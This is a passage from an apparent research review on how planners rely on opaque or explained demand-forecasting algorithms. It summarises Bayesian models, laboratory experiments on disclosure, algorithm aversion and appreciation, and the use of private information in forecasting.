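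Accurate explanations help good models and hurt poor ones. Half of a good model's large misses come from missing promotions, and her confidence after a miss averages about 42%. Only a sixth of a poor model's large misses have that cause, so her confidence averages about 29%. An explanation that wrongly blamed a missing promotion would keep her confidence at 60% when it should have dropped.

Few planners could supply the 10% and the 30%, and opacity makes this harder. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) points out that Bayes' rule requires a fairly precise idea of how the information came about, which people often lack, so they may do something simpler. In an experiment on AI recommendations of unknown origin, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people left their beliefs unchanged in 78.6% of cases. This mostly happened when their beliefs already fitted the recommendation,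 so it doesn't mean they were ignoring the AI. However, the 32 of 377 participants who never changed a belief were more confident in their own estimates than the other participants were, and thought the AI less accurate.

### Why a planner may never learn whether the model is better

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) studies a decision maker who, unlike the Bayesian planner, doesn't see every miss. She repeatedly decides whether to act, for example by ordering a biopsy. She has a machine's recommendation as well as her own judgement, but doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. She combines the recommendation with her judgement by Bayes' rule and acts if the chance that action is needed is high enough.

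De Véricourt and Gurkan model a decision-maker who learns whether a machine was right only if she acts. If a doctor orders no biopsy, for example, nobody learns whether there was a tumour, so her opinion of the machine doesn't change. They call this verification bias. Their model doesn't include opacity, but opacity helps explain why she can judge the machine only by outcomes. If the advice came from a moving average, she could also judge it by its formula.

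The closest equivalent in a shop is the decision to stock a new product. If the buyer lists it, she soon sees whether it sells. If she turns it down, she never does. Suppose she considers 100 new products, of which 10 would sell well. A machine better than her would recommend 90% of the good products and 10% of the flops, while a worse one would recommend 60% and 20%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

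Say the machine is the better one, and she is 90% sure of this and follows it. She lists 18 products, nine of which sell and nine of which flop. Each success multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and each flop multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5. Together that makes

1.5<sup>9</sup> × 0.5<sup>9</sup> = 0.75<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.075

and her confidence falls from 90% to about 40%, although the machine performed exactly as a better machine should. She never sees the 81 flops it kept out of the shop.

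With so little confidence in the machine, she goes back to her own judgement. She now lists some products that the machine advised against and sees that its warnings were often right. Her confidence in it recovers, she follows it again, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that her belief never settles if the machine is better and cases that call for action are rare enough. With the numbers above, this happens when fewer than about 16% of new products would sell well. If more would, she eventually learns that the machine is better.

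She can make the opposite mistake when good products are common. Suppose 40 of the 100 would sell and the machine is the worse one. It recommends 24 of the 40 good products and 12 of the 60 flops. She sees two successes for every flop, and her odds that the machine is better roughly quadruple. She never sees that the 16 good products it rejected would have sold, because they don't reach the shelf. In such cases her belief settles, but whether it settles on the right answer depends on chance.

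De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a decision maker who gives the machine's errors too much weight. If this bias is strong enough, she eventually rejects a better machine permanently, though the bias also protects her from adopting a worse one.

The buyer in the first example overlooked the number of rejections. A better machine rejects 82 of the 100 products and a worse one only 76, so the number is informative even if she never learns how the rejected products would have sold. If she had counted the rejections as well as the sales, the odds that the machine is better would have risen about 38-fold. In the appendix to their paper, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a decision maker who uses this kind of evidence learns the truth. A decision maker who sees the outcome every time, whether or not she acts, also learns the truth.

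That second condition roughly holds for routine replenishment, except when stockouts hide lost sales. The shampoo sells every week whichever forecast the planner uses, and the software can store the forecast she rejected and compare it with sales. The model therefore fits new products and trial listings much better than weekly reorders. Even with weekly reorders, though, a planner with 800 items may never check how her rejected forecasts would have done, so the stored data may not help her.

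Some of the model's other assumptions are doubtful for a shop. The model assumes that the machine's quality never changes, but a company may retrain its network every month. It also assumes that the decision maker never experiments, because every case is too important, but a shop could list ten rejected products to see what happens.

Learning can also go wrong when people stop trying advice after a bad experience. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that if people collect fewer observations after poor results, most may end up too pessimistic, even if they all apply Bayes' rule correctly and their average belief is right. Those who start with bad luck don't gather the evidence that would correct their beliefs. One kitchen player in Lee and Sinchaisri's paper tried the algorithm's tip once, needed 41 steps, and dropped it. The player then took 38 steps in every later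 round, when 34 were possible.

### Limited attention

In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı and colleagues study how a machine's input changes the way people direct their attention, leaving aside doubts about the machine. They use the rational inattention framework, in which people can always find out more about a decision, but doing so takes mental effort, so they choose how closely to look. The machine gives them accurate but sometimes incomplete information without any mental effort on their part.

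In this model, machine input always makes decisions more accurate overall, but it can increase particular kinds of error, such as false positives. It can also make people work harder when they are most short of attention, for example under time pressure or while multitasking.

In a simplified example, a planner has to decide which of 100 products need a large extra order, and 10 of them do. With the time she has, her checks are right 80% of the time, and an unneeded order costs as much as a missed one. If she checked all 100, she would pick out 8 of the 10 that need the order and 18 that don't. Even a product she picked out would probably not need the order, so checking is pointless. She orders nothing extra and makes 10 mistakes.

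Then a machine correctly rules out 80 products, leaving 20, of which 10 need the order. Checking is now worthwhile, so she checks all 20. She finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly orders 2 others. Her mistakes fall from 10 to 4, but she has made 20 checks and 2 unnecessary orders, having made none of either before. On the effort-saving account, we would expect less checking.

Someone with hundreds of forecasts to approve is likely to have little attention for each one, which can lower reliance even without distrust. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes an app that warned customers when their bank balance was about to fall below zero. Many did nothing, although they had no reason to doubt the warning, and more of them responded when the messages were simpler.

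The assumption that machine input is accurate fits demand forecasting less well, because a forecast can't rule out a surge in demand. Without a list of inputs, the planner may also spend time on something the forecast already includes. But reading a long explanation for every forecast could leave her with less attention for the products themselves.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

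Researchers could give everyone identical forecasts and change only the description of the method. If people mainly need to check the advice, disclosure should raise reliance most for a simple method, because it is the easiest to follow. The expectations account predicts that disclosing a simple method will lower reliance. Researchers could also ask participants beforehand what kind of method they expect. Those who expect a simple formula should be less disappointed by an average than those who expect something elaborate.

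Which forecasts people override can also help show why opacity affects reliance. If planners can't tell a wrong forecast from one that is surprising but sound, opacity should reduce reliance mainly on forecasts far from their own estimates. If planners tend to dispute a model's rules when they can see them, they should override its forecasts mostly when they can name a flaw, such as a missing promotion. A planner who moves a fixed share of the way towards every forecast, a habit known as naive advice weighting, would show neither pattern.

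Changes in workload can show whether planners accept forecasts to save effort or because they believe the network is sophisticated. A planner who is saving effort should accept more forecasts, including obviously wrong ones, and open fewer sales charts as her queue gets longer. One who believes the network is sophisticated should accept its forecasts even on a quiet day. *Verification Learning Theory* also specifies that its account of checking fails if people who consider an assistant less reliable do not check its answers more when they could simply copy them.

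After a large forecast miss, researchers could give some planners an explanation that attributes the miss to a missing promotion and others one that reveals a fault in the model. A planner who reasons like the one in the Bayesian example should keep her confidence in the model after the first explanation and lose some after the second. If both explanations reassure planners equally, something other than the content is reassuring them.

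To test for selective learning, a company could show planners how the proposals they rejected would have turned out. If planners were overriding a better model only because they never saw this evidence, they should gradually override it less. Planners who keep overriding the model after seeing for weeks that its proposals would have done better must have some other reason.

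## Laboratory experiments that show or hide how the model works

Since 2018, several research groups have given people the same advice but varied what those people knew about the model behind it. Most of these experiments used online participants and models much simpler than a neural network. The exception is the University of Cologne study, whose participants' ratings of understanding and complexity appear earlier in this report.

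### One set of forecasts under three descriptions

In May 2020, Haubitz and colleagues recruited 509 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw charts of ten periods of demand for each of ten products and forecast demand in the next period. Demand varied randomly around a fixed level, with a standard deviation of 30% of that level. Participants heard about the algorithm only after finishing all ten forecasts, so its description could not affect their first estimates. They then saw its advice and could revise their forecasts. They learned the actual demand only at the end, so they could not judge the algorithm by its results.

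Depending on the group, the advice came from an unexplained algorithm, a ten-period average or a neural network. The network, trained on 100,000 similar demand histories, gave the same forecasts for these products as the average did. In the 2022 journal version of the study, Haubitz and colleagues also report how often participants ignored the advice, met it halfway or adopted it in full:

| | Unexplained algorithm | Explained average | Explained neural network |
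|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 171 | 171 | 167 |
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Ignored the advice | 23% | 42% | 20% |
| Met it halfway | 12% | 7% | 11% |
| Adopted it in full | 19% | 17% | 28% |
| Mean absolute error (units) | 111 | 135 | 107 |

Explaining the average lowered the weight participants gave its advice by 13 percentage points, and explaining the network raised it by 6. Both differences were statistically significant, but the evidence for the second was weaker, with a 1.9% probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect (p = 0.019). Participants gave the explained average less weight mainly because they ignored it almost twice as often as they ignored the unexplained algorithm. They gave the explained network more weight mainly because more of them adopted its forecasts outright.

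The advice alone had a mean absolute error of 66 units. Even the best possible forecast differs slightly from the true level because it uses only ten noisy periods. For a product with average demand of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 300, the ten-period average has a standard deviation of 300/√10, or about 95 units. Participants who copied the advice would still have had a much lower error than any of the three groups. The group with the explained average had a 21% higher error than the group with no explanation, while the network's slight advantage was not significant.

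If a company replaces a moving average with an unexplained neural network, its planners go from a method they can follow to one they can't, so the relevant comparison is between the first two columns. In the experiment, people without an explanation put 13 points more weight on the same forecasts, and a field experiment at a fashion company found a difference in the same direction.

Disappointment with the average explains only part of this gap. Participants rated how valuable they expected the recommendations to be on a seven-point scale, giving averages of 5.57 for the unexplained algorithm, 4.90 for the explained average and 5.47 for the explained network. Haubitz and colleagues estimate that the lower rating accounts for about 5 of the 13 points that the explained average lost. The explained network was not rated more valuable than the unexplained algorithm, yet people followed it more,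 so the ratings provide no evidence that its complexity impressed them.

### When people know that demand is flat

Haubitz and colleagues repeated the experiment in September 2021 with two changes. They told all participants at the start that demand for each product fluctuated randomly around a constant level. They also replaced the neural network with a linear regression, which fits a straight line through past demand and tests whether its slope differs from zero.

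This time the description made little difference. The three groups put similar weight on the advice, and the mean absolute error was 118 for the unexplained algorithm and 121 for the explained average. People who know that demand is flat have little reason to think an average is too simple.

Haubitz and colleagues conclude from both experiments that people respond to whether an algorithm's complexity seems right for the task, not to the algorithm itself. This seems well supported for the average, although the two experiments took place 16 months apart with different participants. It is less clear for neural networks, because the second experiment didn't include one. The evidence that explaining a neural network raises reliance comes from a single group of 167 people.

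A planner who learns that her software averages past sales is probably more like the participants in the first experiment than those in the second. She knows about promotions and holidays, and for many products the company couldn't truthfully tell her that demand is flat. Demand may be flat for a steady seller such as table salt, and then the company could tell her so along with the formula.

In the Cologne group's classroom exercise on spare parts, the algorithm ranked parts by their chance of being needed divided by their weight, and packed them in that order up to a weight limit. Among the 541 students who finished, those given no explanation of the algorithm adopted its recommended selection in 77% of rounds, compared with 69% for those given one. The explanation didn't raise ratings of how understandable the algorithm was, which averaged 5.3 without it and 5.2 with it, and it lowered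 ratings of the algorithm's competence and reliability. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2020), in *Keep It Mystic?*, had also reported that explaining a simple forecasting algorithm reduced its use and made the final forecasts worse.

### How much to explain, and which part

More disclosure can also raise reliance. In *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking* (Pinzger, 2025), online participants played the head of a toy company who had to set a sales forecast for a new product. A product manager predicted 70,000 units and a data scientist's algorithm predicted 50,000. Some participants also read how the algorithm worked, for example that it classified news articles and social media posts as positive or negative. Everyone then divided 100% between the two sources to show how much weight they had given each. A second experiment compared three levels of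 detail, and more detail raised reliance on the algorithm up to a threshold.

An algorithm that reads the news is more elaborate than most people expect, so this result fits the expectations account. But Pinzger measured reliance by asking people about it, after a single decision with no correct answer. Pinzger also excluded 104 of the 300 participants in the first experiment, nearly all because they failed a question about the algorithm's data. The groups had read different amounts about the algorithm before answering that question, so the exclusions may have made the groups less comparable.

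An explanation's content may matter as much as its length. In the 2024 conference paper *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had 609 online participants run a simulated bread shop. Every day they ordered loaves before knowing demand, as in the newsvendor problem. For 30 rounds, all but a control group placed an order, saw an algorithm's recommendation and either kept their own quantity or switched. The algorithm, which was not a neural network, adjusted its recommendation step by step in response to past sales, and the researchers could draw it as a decision tree.

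| What participants received | Recommendations adopted | Trust afterwards (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Plus the reasoning behind the design | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| Plus the steps of the calculation | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Plus both explanations | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Plus the algorithm's running profit | 48.2% | 4.84 |

Only the combination of both explanations lowered adoption significantly at the 0.05 level compared with the recommendation alone (p = 0.015). For the calculation steps alone, p was 0.074. Given ten possible comparisons between groups, this is moderate evidence that explaining the calculation lowers reliance.

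Altintas and colleagues attribute the pattern to "computational overconfidence". Participants' comments suggested that those who could follow the calculation believed they could improve on it. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm. On average, participants would have made about 10% more profit by always following it.

The group with both explanations adopted the fewest recommendations but reported the second-highest trust. Trust and reliance differed even more clearly when demand uncertainty varied. When demand ranged from 50 to 950 loaves, participants adopted 48% of recommendations and rated their trust at 3.82. When it ranged from 450 to 550, they adopted only 37.5%, but their trust was a full point higher. Participants lost little by ignoring the algorithm in the stable market, where always following it would have raised profit by 3%, compared with 27% in the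 volatile market.

In the volatile market, adoption also fell by about one percentage point per round. Altintas and colleagues suspect that participants judged each recommendation by how close it came to that day's demand. The algorithm was designed for profit over many days, and even an optimal order will often miss demand by hundreds of loaves when demand varies that much.

Participants trusted the algorithm more when they saw its profit next to their own, but the small increase in adoption was not significant. The researchers recruited the group that saw both profits four months after the others, which makes the comparison less reliable.

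### Showing the parts of each forecast

A company can also show how each individual forecast comes together. Feddersen tested this in 2024 with Prophet, a forecasting model that adds up a general level of sales, seasonal patterns and the effects of events. Prophet is not a neural network, and its sums are easy to follow. For one food product at Walmart, the forecast for Memorial Day 2016, a Monday, was:

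72 (general level) − 28.4 (time of year) − 16.5 (Monday) + 43.1 (Memorial Day) = 70.2

Participants reviewed 14-day forecasts for three products and could change them before signing off. The opaque screen showed only past sales and the forecast. The transparent screen added the forecast's components, and an adjustable version also let users alter them, for example by redrawing the yearly pattern. After exclusions, 230 participants remained.

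| | Opaque | Components shown | Components adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts adjusted | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Adjustment volume | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Error relative to Prophet's | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Standard deviation of that ratio | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

Adjustment volume is the total change a user made, divided by the total change that would have made the forecast perfect. It was significantly lower on both screens that showed components than on the opaque one. Transparency therefore led people to adjust less, but the differences in average error were not significant, so the experiment does not show that it made their forecasts more accurate.

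On the adjustable screen, volume fell only because users left more forecasts alone. The average size of the changes users did make (volume divided by the share of forecasts adjusted) was about 0.44 for the opaque screen, 0.32 with components shown and 0.52 with components adjustable. Moving the Monday effect changes every Monday in the forecast, so a small adjustment can make the forecast much worse. Four of the five largest adjustments came from the adjustable screen, and in all four the user had changed components instead of single days.

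Satisfaction differed significantly only between the opaque and adjustable screens. Users of the adjustable screen also rated their understanding of the model lowest, while users of the opaque screen, who had received no explanation, rated theirs highest. Feddersen suggests that the extra controls made people notice how much they didn't understand. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found a related illusion. People who merely believed they could look up an explanation felt they understood the algorithm, and this could lead them to rely on it without good reason.

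Two features of Feddersen's design may have inflated the number of adjustments on the opaque screen. Participants earned a bonus for improving on Prophet but lost nothing for making a forecast worse, so adjusting carried no financial risk. The three screens were also separate jobs on Mechanical Turk. The opaque one required less reading, so it paid more per hour, which may have attracted experienced workers who recognised that they could adjust without risk.

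On average, participants' adjustments improved forecasts only for products where Prophet was less accurate than simple exponential smoothing. For one product, Prophet's forecast was too low, and participants improved it considerably. They could see the error on the chart without knowing anything about the model.

### Noticing a large mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's bad forecasts more easily when they can look for the flaw in its formula. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some saw the formula and others saw only the predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features of the apartment or eight. The predictions were the same in all the main comparisons.

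The two-feature formula for New York added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Anyone who read it could have seen that it would overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, because it added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which hardly any buyer would pay.

Yet in the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this apartment's price less than people who didn't. Participants with the two-feature formula were better at anticipating the model's predictions than those with the eight-feature black box, and in the first experiment they also reported more confidence in them. But on ordinary apartments, both groups followed the model about equally closely.

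Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed mistakes. The formula gave participants more numbers to read, which may have distracted them from the odd layout. Participants also had to guess the model's prediction before they saw it. Those with the formula could guess it well, so they started from a price that was too high. Those without the formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower price and may have stayed closer to it.

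In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they heard about the model, and the difference in catching mistakes disappeared. The fourth experiment dropped both the guessing step and the first estimate, and people who saw the formula were again worse at catching mistakes. Some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people moved further from the inflated price, and the formula no longer made a significant difference. A forecasting screen could similarly warn a planner when an order is ten times the usual size, whatever model produced it.

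These results differ from the Cologne ones, where showing people a simple method made them rely on it less. This may be because people expect an algorithm to look more like a regression formula with dollar amounts than an average of ten numbers. Experience with the model is a less likely explanation. Participants in the first apartment experiment did practise on ten apartments and see the true prices, while the Cologne participants had no feedback until the end. But the third apartment experiment had no practice rounds with the model, and weight on advice still didn't differ significantly between the simple formula and the complex black box.

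### People with a model compared with the model alone

Disclosure had a modest effect on performance compared with the loss from departing from the model's advice. The Cologne participants would have cut their error by at least 38% by copying the advice, whichever description they had read. The bread-shop managers earned less profit than they would have by following the model, Feddersen's participants made Prophet's forecasts slightly worse on average, and people pricing ordinary apartments were less accurate than the regression.

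Such losses are common in other fields too. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. MIT Sloan reports that the analysis covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, and that the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations were more promising in tasks where people outperformed the AI. Because the average covers many tasks and kinds of AI, it is weak evidence of how much a planner would add to a particular demand forecast.

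The meta-analysis also doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) builds on it and argues that experiments need to give people a chance to learn how to work with an AI, and to test whether they do. This criticism applies to the main Cologne experiment, where participants saw actual demand only after their last forecast. But feedback alone may not be enough. The bread-shop managers could calculate their profit after every round, and in the volatile market they still followed a better algorithm less and less.

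### From online participants to planners

Few of the people in these experiments forecast demand for a living. Feddersen looked for people who worked in management or sales, or students who wanted to, but the participants had no experience with the products. In Cologne, 626 volunteers failed the comprehension questions on their first attempt and could not take part. Those who remained probably read the explanations more carefully than a planner with 800 items to approve would.

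The stakes were also small. The Cologne participants earned $1.36 on average for about ten minutes' work. If demand for a product was 1,000 units, a forecast that missed by 100 cost them one cent. They didn't have to justify their forecasts to a manager, so the experiment doesn't show how accountability changes reliance.

The neural network explained to participants was also much smaller than the ones companies use. It took in ten past demand figures, and participants could in principle check its forecasts. Their response to the explanation may not carry over to a network like DeepAR.

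The advice in Cologne was optimal for the simulated demand, and participants knew nothing that the algorithm didn't. More reliance was therefore always better on average, and lower reliance on the explained average counted as a mistake. In a shop, it might not be a mistake. Suppose a planner who knows about a rival's closure makes forecast errors with a standard deviation of 100 bottles, while the moving average's errors have a standard deviation of 130. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the best weight on the moving average is 10,000 / (10,000 + 16,900), or 0.37. The Cologne participants gave the explained average almost exactly this weight, which was far too low in their experiment.

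## Experiments on model errors, private knowledge and effort

Participants in the main Cologne experiment finished their forecasts before they could see the algorithm's errors, and they had no product information beyond what the algorithm used. Planners see forecast errors every week and often have information the model leaves out. Seeing errors and having private information both affect how closely planners follow a black box, whether or not anyone explains it to them.

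### Reactions to visible errors

*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on how people respond to an algorithm's mistakes. Participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and either their own or another participant's. Although the algorithm was more accurate on average, participants who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it. They readily forgave mistakes made by themselves or another participant.

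Losing confidence in a model after a miss can be reasonable, as the Bayesian example showed. These participants' mistake was to judge the algorithm more harshly than they judged a less accurate person. A planner who does the same may abandon a good model, because even the best demand forecast is almost never exactly right. She may react even more strongly if the system is labeled "AI".

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that control-group participants in the 2015 experiments chose the algorithm more often than the person. The 2015 result therefore concerns how people respond after seeing errors, though later papers often cite it as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts slightly.

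### A preference for algorithms over other people

Logg and colleagues tested how people respond to identical advice attributed to an algorithm or to other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The person weighed 164 pounds. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from the guesses of people in an earlier study, and others read that it was those people's average guess. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged the guesses.

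Participants gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. They found it again when participants forecast the chart positions of songs and predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Researchers asked about the attraction experiment predicted the opposite result.

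Both groups in the weight experiment knew that the figure came from earlier participants' guesses, but only one knew that it was a plain average. Some of the 15-point gap may therefore reflect the same disappointment with plain averages that Haubitz and colleagues found. That disappointment probably doesn't explain the whole preference, because the preference also appeared when the human advice was a single participant's estimate.

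The preference for the algorithm's advice weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. In the last experiment, national security professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and this made them less accurate. Planners also forecast for a living, so experiments with online participants may overstate how far planners will follow a model.

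Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied people who checked facts with help from an AI. The participants did not respond strongly enough to its predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information, and less because they underestimated the AI. If the same is true of planners, explaining the neural network would address the smaller part of the problem, and showing them how accurate their past forecasts were might help more.

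### Practitioners who see a track record

Most experiments on algorithm aversion ask people to give up a forecast they have just made. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz argue in *Not So Averse After All* (2025) that this exaggerates the aversion. People may stick with their own forecast because they put work into it and know the reasons behind it, and they might resist a colleague's forecast just as much as an algorithm's.

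Kotzian and colleagues therefore gave 138 people with business experience two ready-made forecasts and no data of their own. Participants played a division's head of finance, who had to report a sales growth forecast to top management. An accountant who regularly did this job predicted growth of 4.2%. The other forecast, 5.9%, came from either a second accountant or an artificial intelligence. Participants also saw how accurate both sources had been in the past. In some groups the two had been equally accurate, and in others the source of the 5.9% forecast had been clearly more accurate.

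| Source of the 5.9% forecast | Average report, equal records | Average report, better record |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Second accountant | 4.70% | 4.88% |

None of these averages differed significantly from the others, so there was no sign of a general aversion to algorithms. Participants did, however, make little use of the track records. In the groups with unequal records, the better source's past errors added up to 7.3 percentage points and the first accountant's to 16.7. If the errors were unrelated and their typical sizes had the same ratio, the best weight on the better source would have been

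16.7² / (16.7² + 7.3²) ≈ 0.84

which gives a forecast of about 5.6%. Participants gave the AI a weight of 30% and the second accountant 40%.

Kotzian and colleagues attribute part of this to selective attention. When the second accountant had the better record, participants rated that accountant's past performance 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. When the AI had the better record, ratings of the AI's past performance were only 0.21 points higher. They conclude that people are more likely to notice when a person does better than when an algorithm does. This evidence is weak, because even the larger effect was significant only at the 10% level. The experiment provides clearer evidence that displaying a good record did little to change participants' forecasts, whether the record was the accountant's or the AI's.

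Kotzian and colleagues found that participants' trust in a source did not significantly predict how much they used its forecast, after controlling for how well participants thought the source had performed. How much they expected top management to trust the source did not matter either. This is some evidence against the idea that planners avoid opaque models because they fear having to defend them, though participants in an online experiment have no real manager to answer to.

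A further experiment with 204 practitioners tested the effect of explaining a forecast. Some participants read how the second source had produced its forecast. The text was the same for the accountant and the AI, since a colleague's forecast can also be opaque if it comes without reasons. The explanation moved the reported forecast towards the second source by 0.23 percentage points for the AI and 0.19 for the accountant, but neither effect was significant.

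These effects may not be small, though. The two forecasts were 1.5 points apart, so 0.23 points corresponds to about 15 percentage points of weight, slightly more than the effect of explaining the average in Cologne. The experiment was too imprecise to tell whether explanations matter this much or not at all. It gives little reason to think that explanations matter more for an algorithm's advice than for a colleague's.

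In the bread-shop inventory ordering experiment by Altintas and colleagues, showing the algorithm's running profit also did not significantly increase the use of its recommendations. Showing planners a new model's accuracy figures may therefore not be enough to get them to follow it.

### Knowing something the model doesn't

A planner with private information should override some forecasts and leave others alone. Suppose she expects to sell 1,000 units each of two products, and an opaque model forecasts 800 for both. She knows that one product will be on promotion, which the model does not take into account, but she knows nothing extra about the other. Mean demand turns out to be 1,000 for the promoted product and 800 for the other. If she averages her estimates with the model's, she forecasts 900 for both and misses each mean by 100.

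Giving the advice more or less weight across the board doesn't solve the problem. With a weight of w on the model's advice, her forecast for the promoted product is 200w too low and her forecast for the other is 200(1 − w) too high. Together these errors always come to

200w + 200(1 − w) = 200

The forecaster can avoid both errors only by ignoring the advice for the promoted product and adopting it for the other. Her average weight on the advice would still be 0.5, the same as if she had averaged her own forecast with the advice for both products. A study that reported only average weights could not distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is off by 100 every time.

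Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong use the term "naive advice weighting" for the habit of always giving a model's advice the same weight. People who do this follow the model too closely when they have valuable private information and not closely enough when they have none. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, online participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to use a fixed weight, which raised their prediction error by 20–61%.

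In another experiment, the researchers added feature transparency, and prediction error fell by 25%. In the two-product example, a list of inputs would show the planner whether the model already allows for the promotion.

A third experiment discouraged participants from mixing the two predictions at all. It steered them towards using only their private information to decide how far to move from the algorithm's prediction, and error fell by 34%. With this method, the planner would start from 800 for both products, add 200 for the promotion and leave the other forecast unchanged. Even if she misjudged the promotion and added 300, she would miss one product by 100 and the other not at all, which is half the total error she would make by averaging.

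Undoing an increase of 20–61% would cut error by 17–38%. The reductions of 25% and 34% fall within that range, so both changes may have removed much of the extra error from naive advice weighting, though these figures come from separate experiments. The results also suggest why a list of inputs can help where a full explanation of the method did not. In Cologne, the explanation of the average led many people to ignore its advice altogether, whereas a list of inputs can help people decide which forecasts to change.

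A planner can also make the opposite mistake and treat information the model has already used as private. Suppose a product normally sells 800 units, and a jump in sales last week justifies a forecast of 900. The planner notices the jump and forecasts 900. The model has used the same sales data and also forecasts 900. If she takes the model's forecast as independent confirmation that demand is rising, she may raise hers to 1,000, counting the same jump twice.

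Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) covers this error, among other subjects, and models a person who has private information and combines it imperfectly with an AI's recommendation. In the model, the benefit of the advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. Opacity makes this hard to judge, because a planner who can't see the AI's inputs can't tell how far its evidence overlaps with her own.

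In an experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, contextual information that the AI did not have, or both. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. For a planner, the equivalent information might be a call from a store manager about a local festival.

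### A neural network's plans in a supply-chain game

Most of these experiments used simple algorithms or merely described the advice as coming from an algorithm. *Report on 'Bringing Algorithms to Practice'* (van Jaarsveld, Spiliotopoulou and Tan, 2024) describes a supply-chain game at Tilburg University that used a real neural network. In 2023, 150 people played three games of ten rounds each for money. They supplied smartphones to the Netherlands and Germany and game computers to the Netherlands. Each round, they had six tokens to spend on components or finished products, and they decided what to assemble and how many phones to ship to Germany. They learned the round's demand only afterwards.

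The researchers had trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions in a simulation and adjusts its weights to favour those that score well. In an earlier trial, it had beaten about 50 people who faced the same demand. Players with access to the network learned little about how it worked, but they could preview its plan for the round and apply it with one click or change it.

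Players used the plan unchanged in about half of the rounds. They changed it less often as they gained experience, and those who viewed AI more favourably in a survey beforehand also changed it less. Larger changes went with lower scores, but the relationship was weak. Scores fell by 0.005 points per round for each unit of accumulated changes, and this may partly reflect that weaker players changed more. It makes sense that changes didn't help, since the network had trained on this game and players had no private information.

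The evidence on whether the plans improved results is mixed. One group had the plans in the second and third games, one only in the second, one only in the third, and a baseline group never had them.

The two groups that already had the plans played under identical conditions until the end of the second game, but only one of them scored significantly higher than the baseline group in that game (p = 0.031). In the third game, the groups' scores did not differ significantly. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues conclude that the tool helps only less experienced players. Chance seems as good an explanation, because the two identically treated groups had such different results.

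The players also didn't learn from the network. Those who had its plans in the second game and lost them in the third improved no more over the three games than the baseline group did. An opaque plan shows what to order but not why, which may make it hard to learn from. The experiment can't confirm this because nobody received an explained plan or a simple rule for comparison.

### When better advice reduces effort

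A planner can also follow a model too readily. Dell'Acqua uses a small mathematical model to show how better advice can lead to worse decisions. In the model, a person can either accept a machine's recommendation or work out the right answer. Working it out always succeeds but takes effort, so it is worthwhile only if the machine's recommendation leaves enough doubt.

Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to a planner, and checking a recommendation always leads to the right decision but takes effort worth 0.1. If she is 85% sure of the recommendation, accepting it is worth 0.85 and checking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so she checks and is always right. If a better machine leaves her 95% sure, accepting is worth 0.95, so she stops checking and is wrong 5% of the time. Her decisions are less accurate with the better machine, but the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses.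 Her employer, who bears the cost of the mistakes, may prefer that she check.

Algorithm aversion is useful in this model. If the planner wrongly believed that the better machine left her only 85% sure, she would keep checking and make no mistakes. This assumes that a check always reveals the truth, but no check can reveal next week's demand. The argument therefore fits errors that a planner can look up, such as a promotion entered in the wrong week, much better than ordinary forecasting errors.

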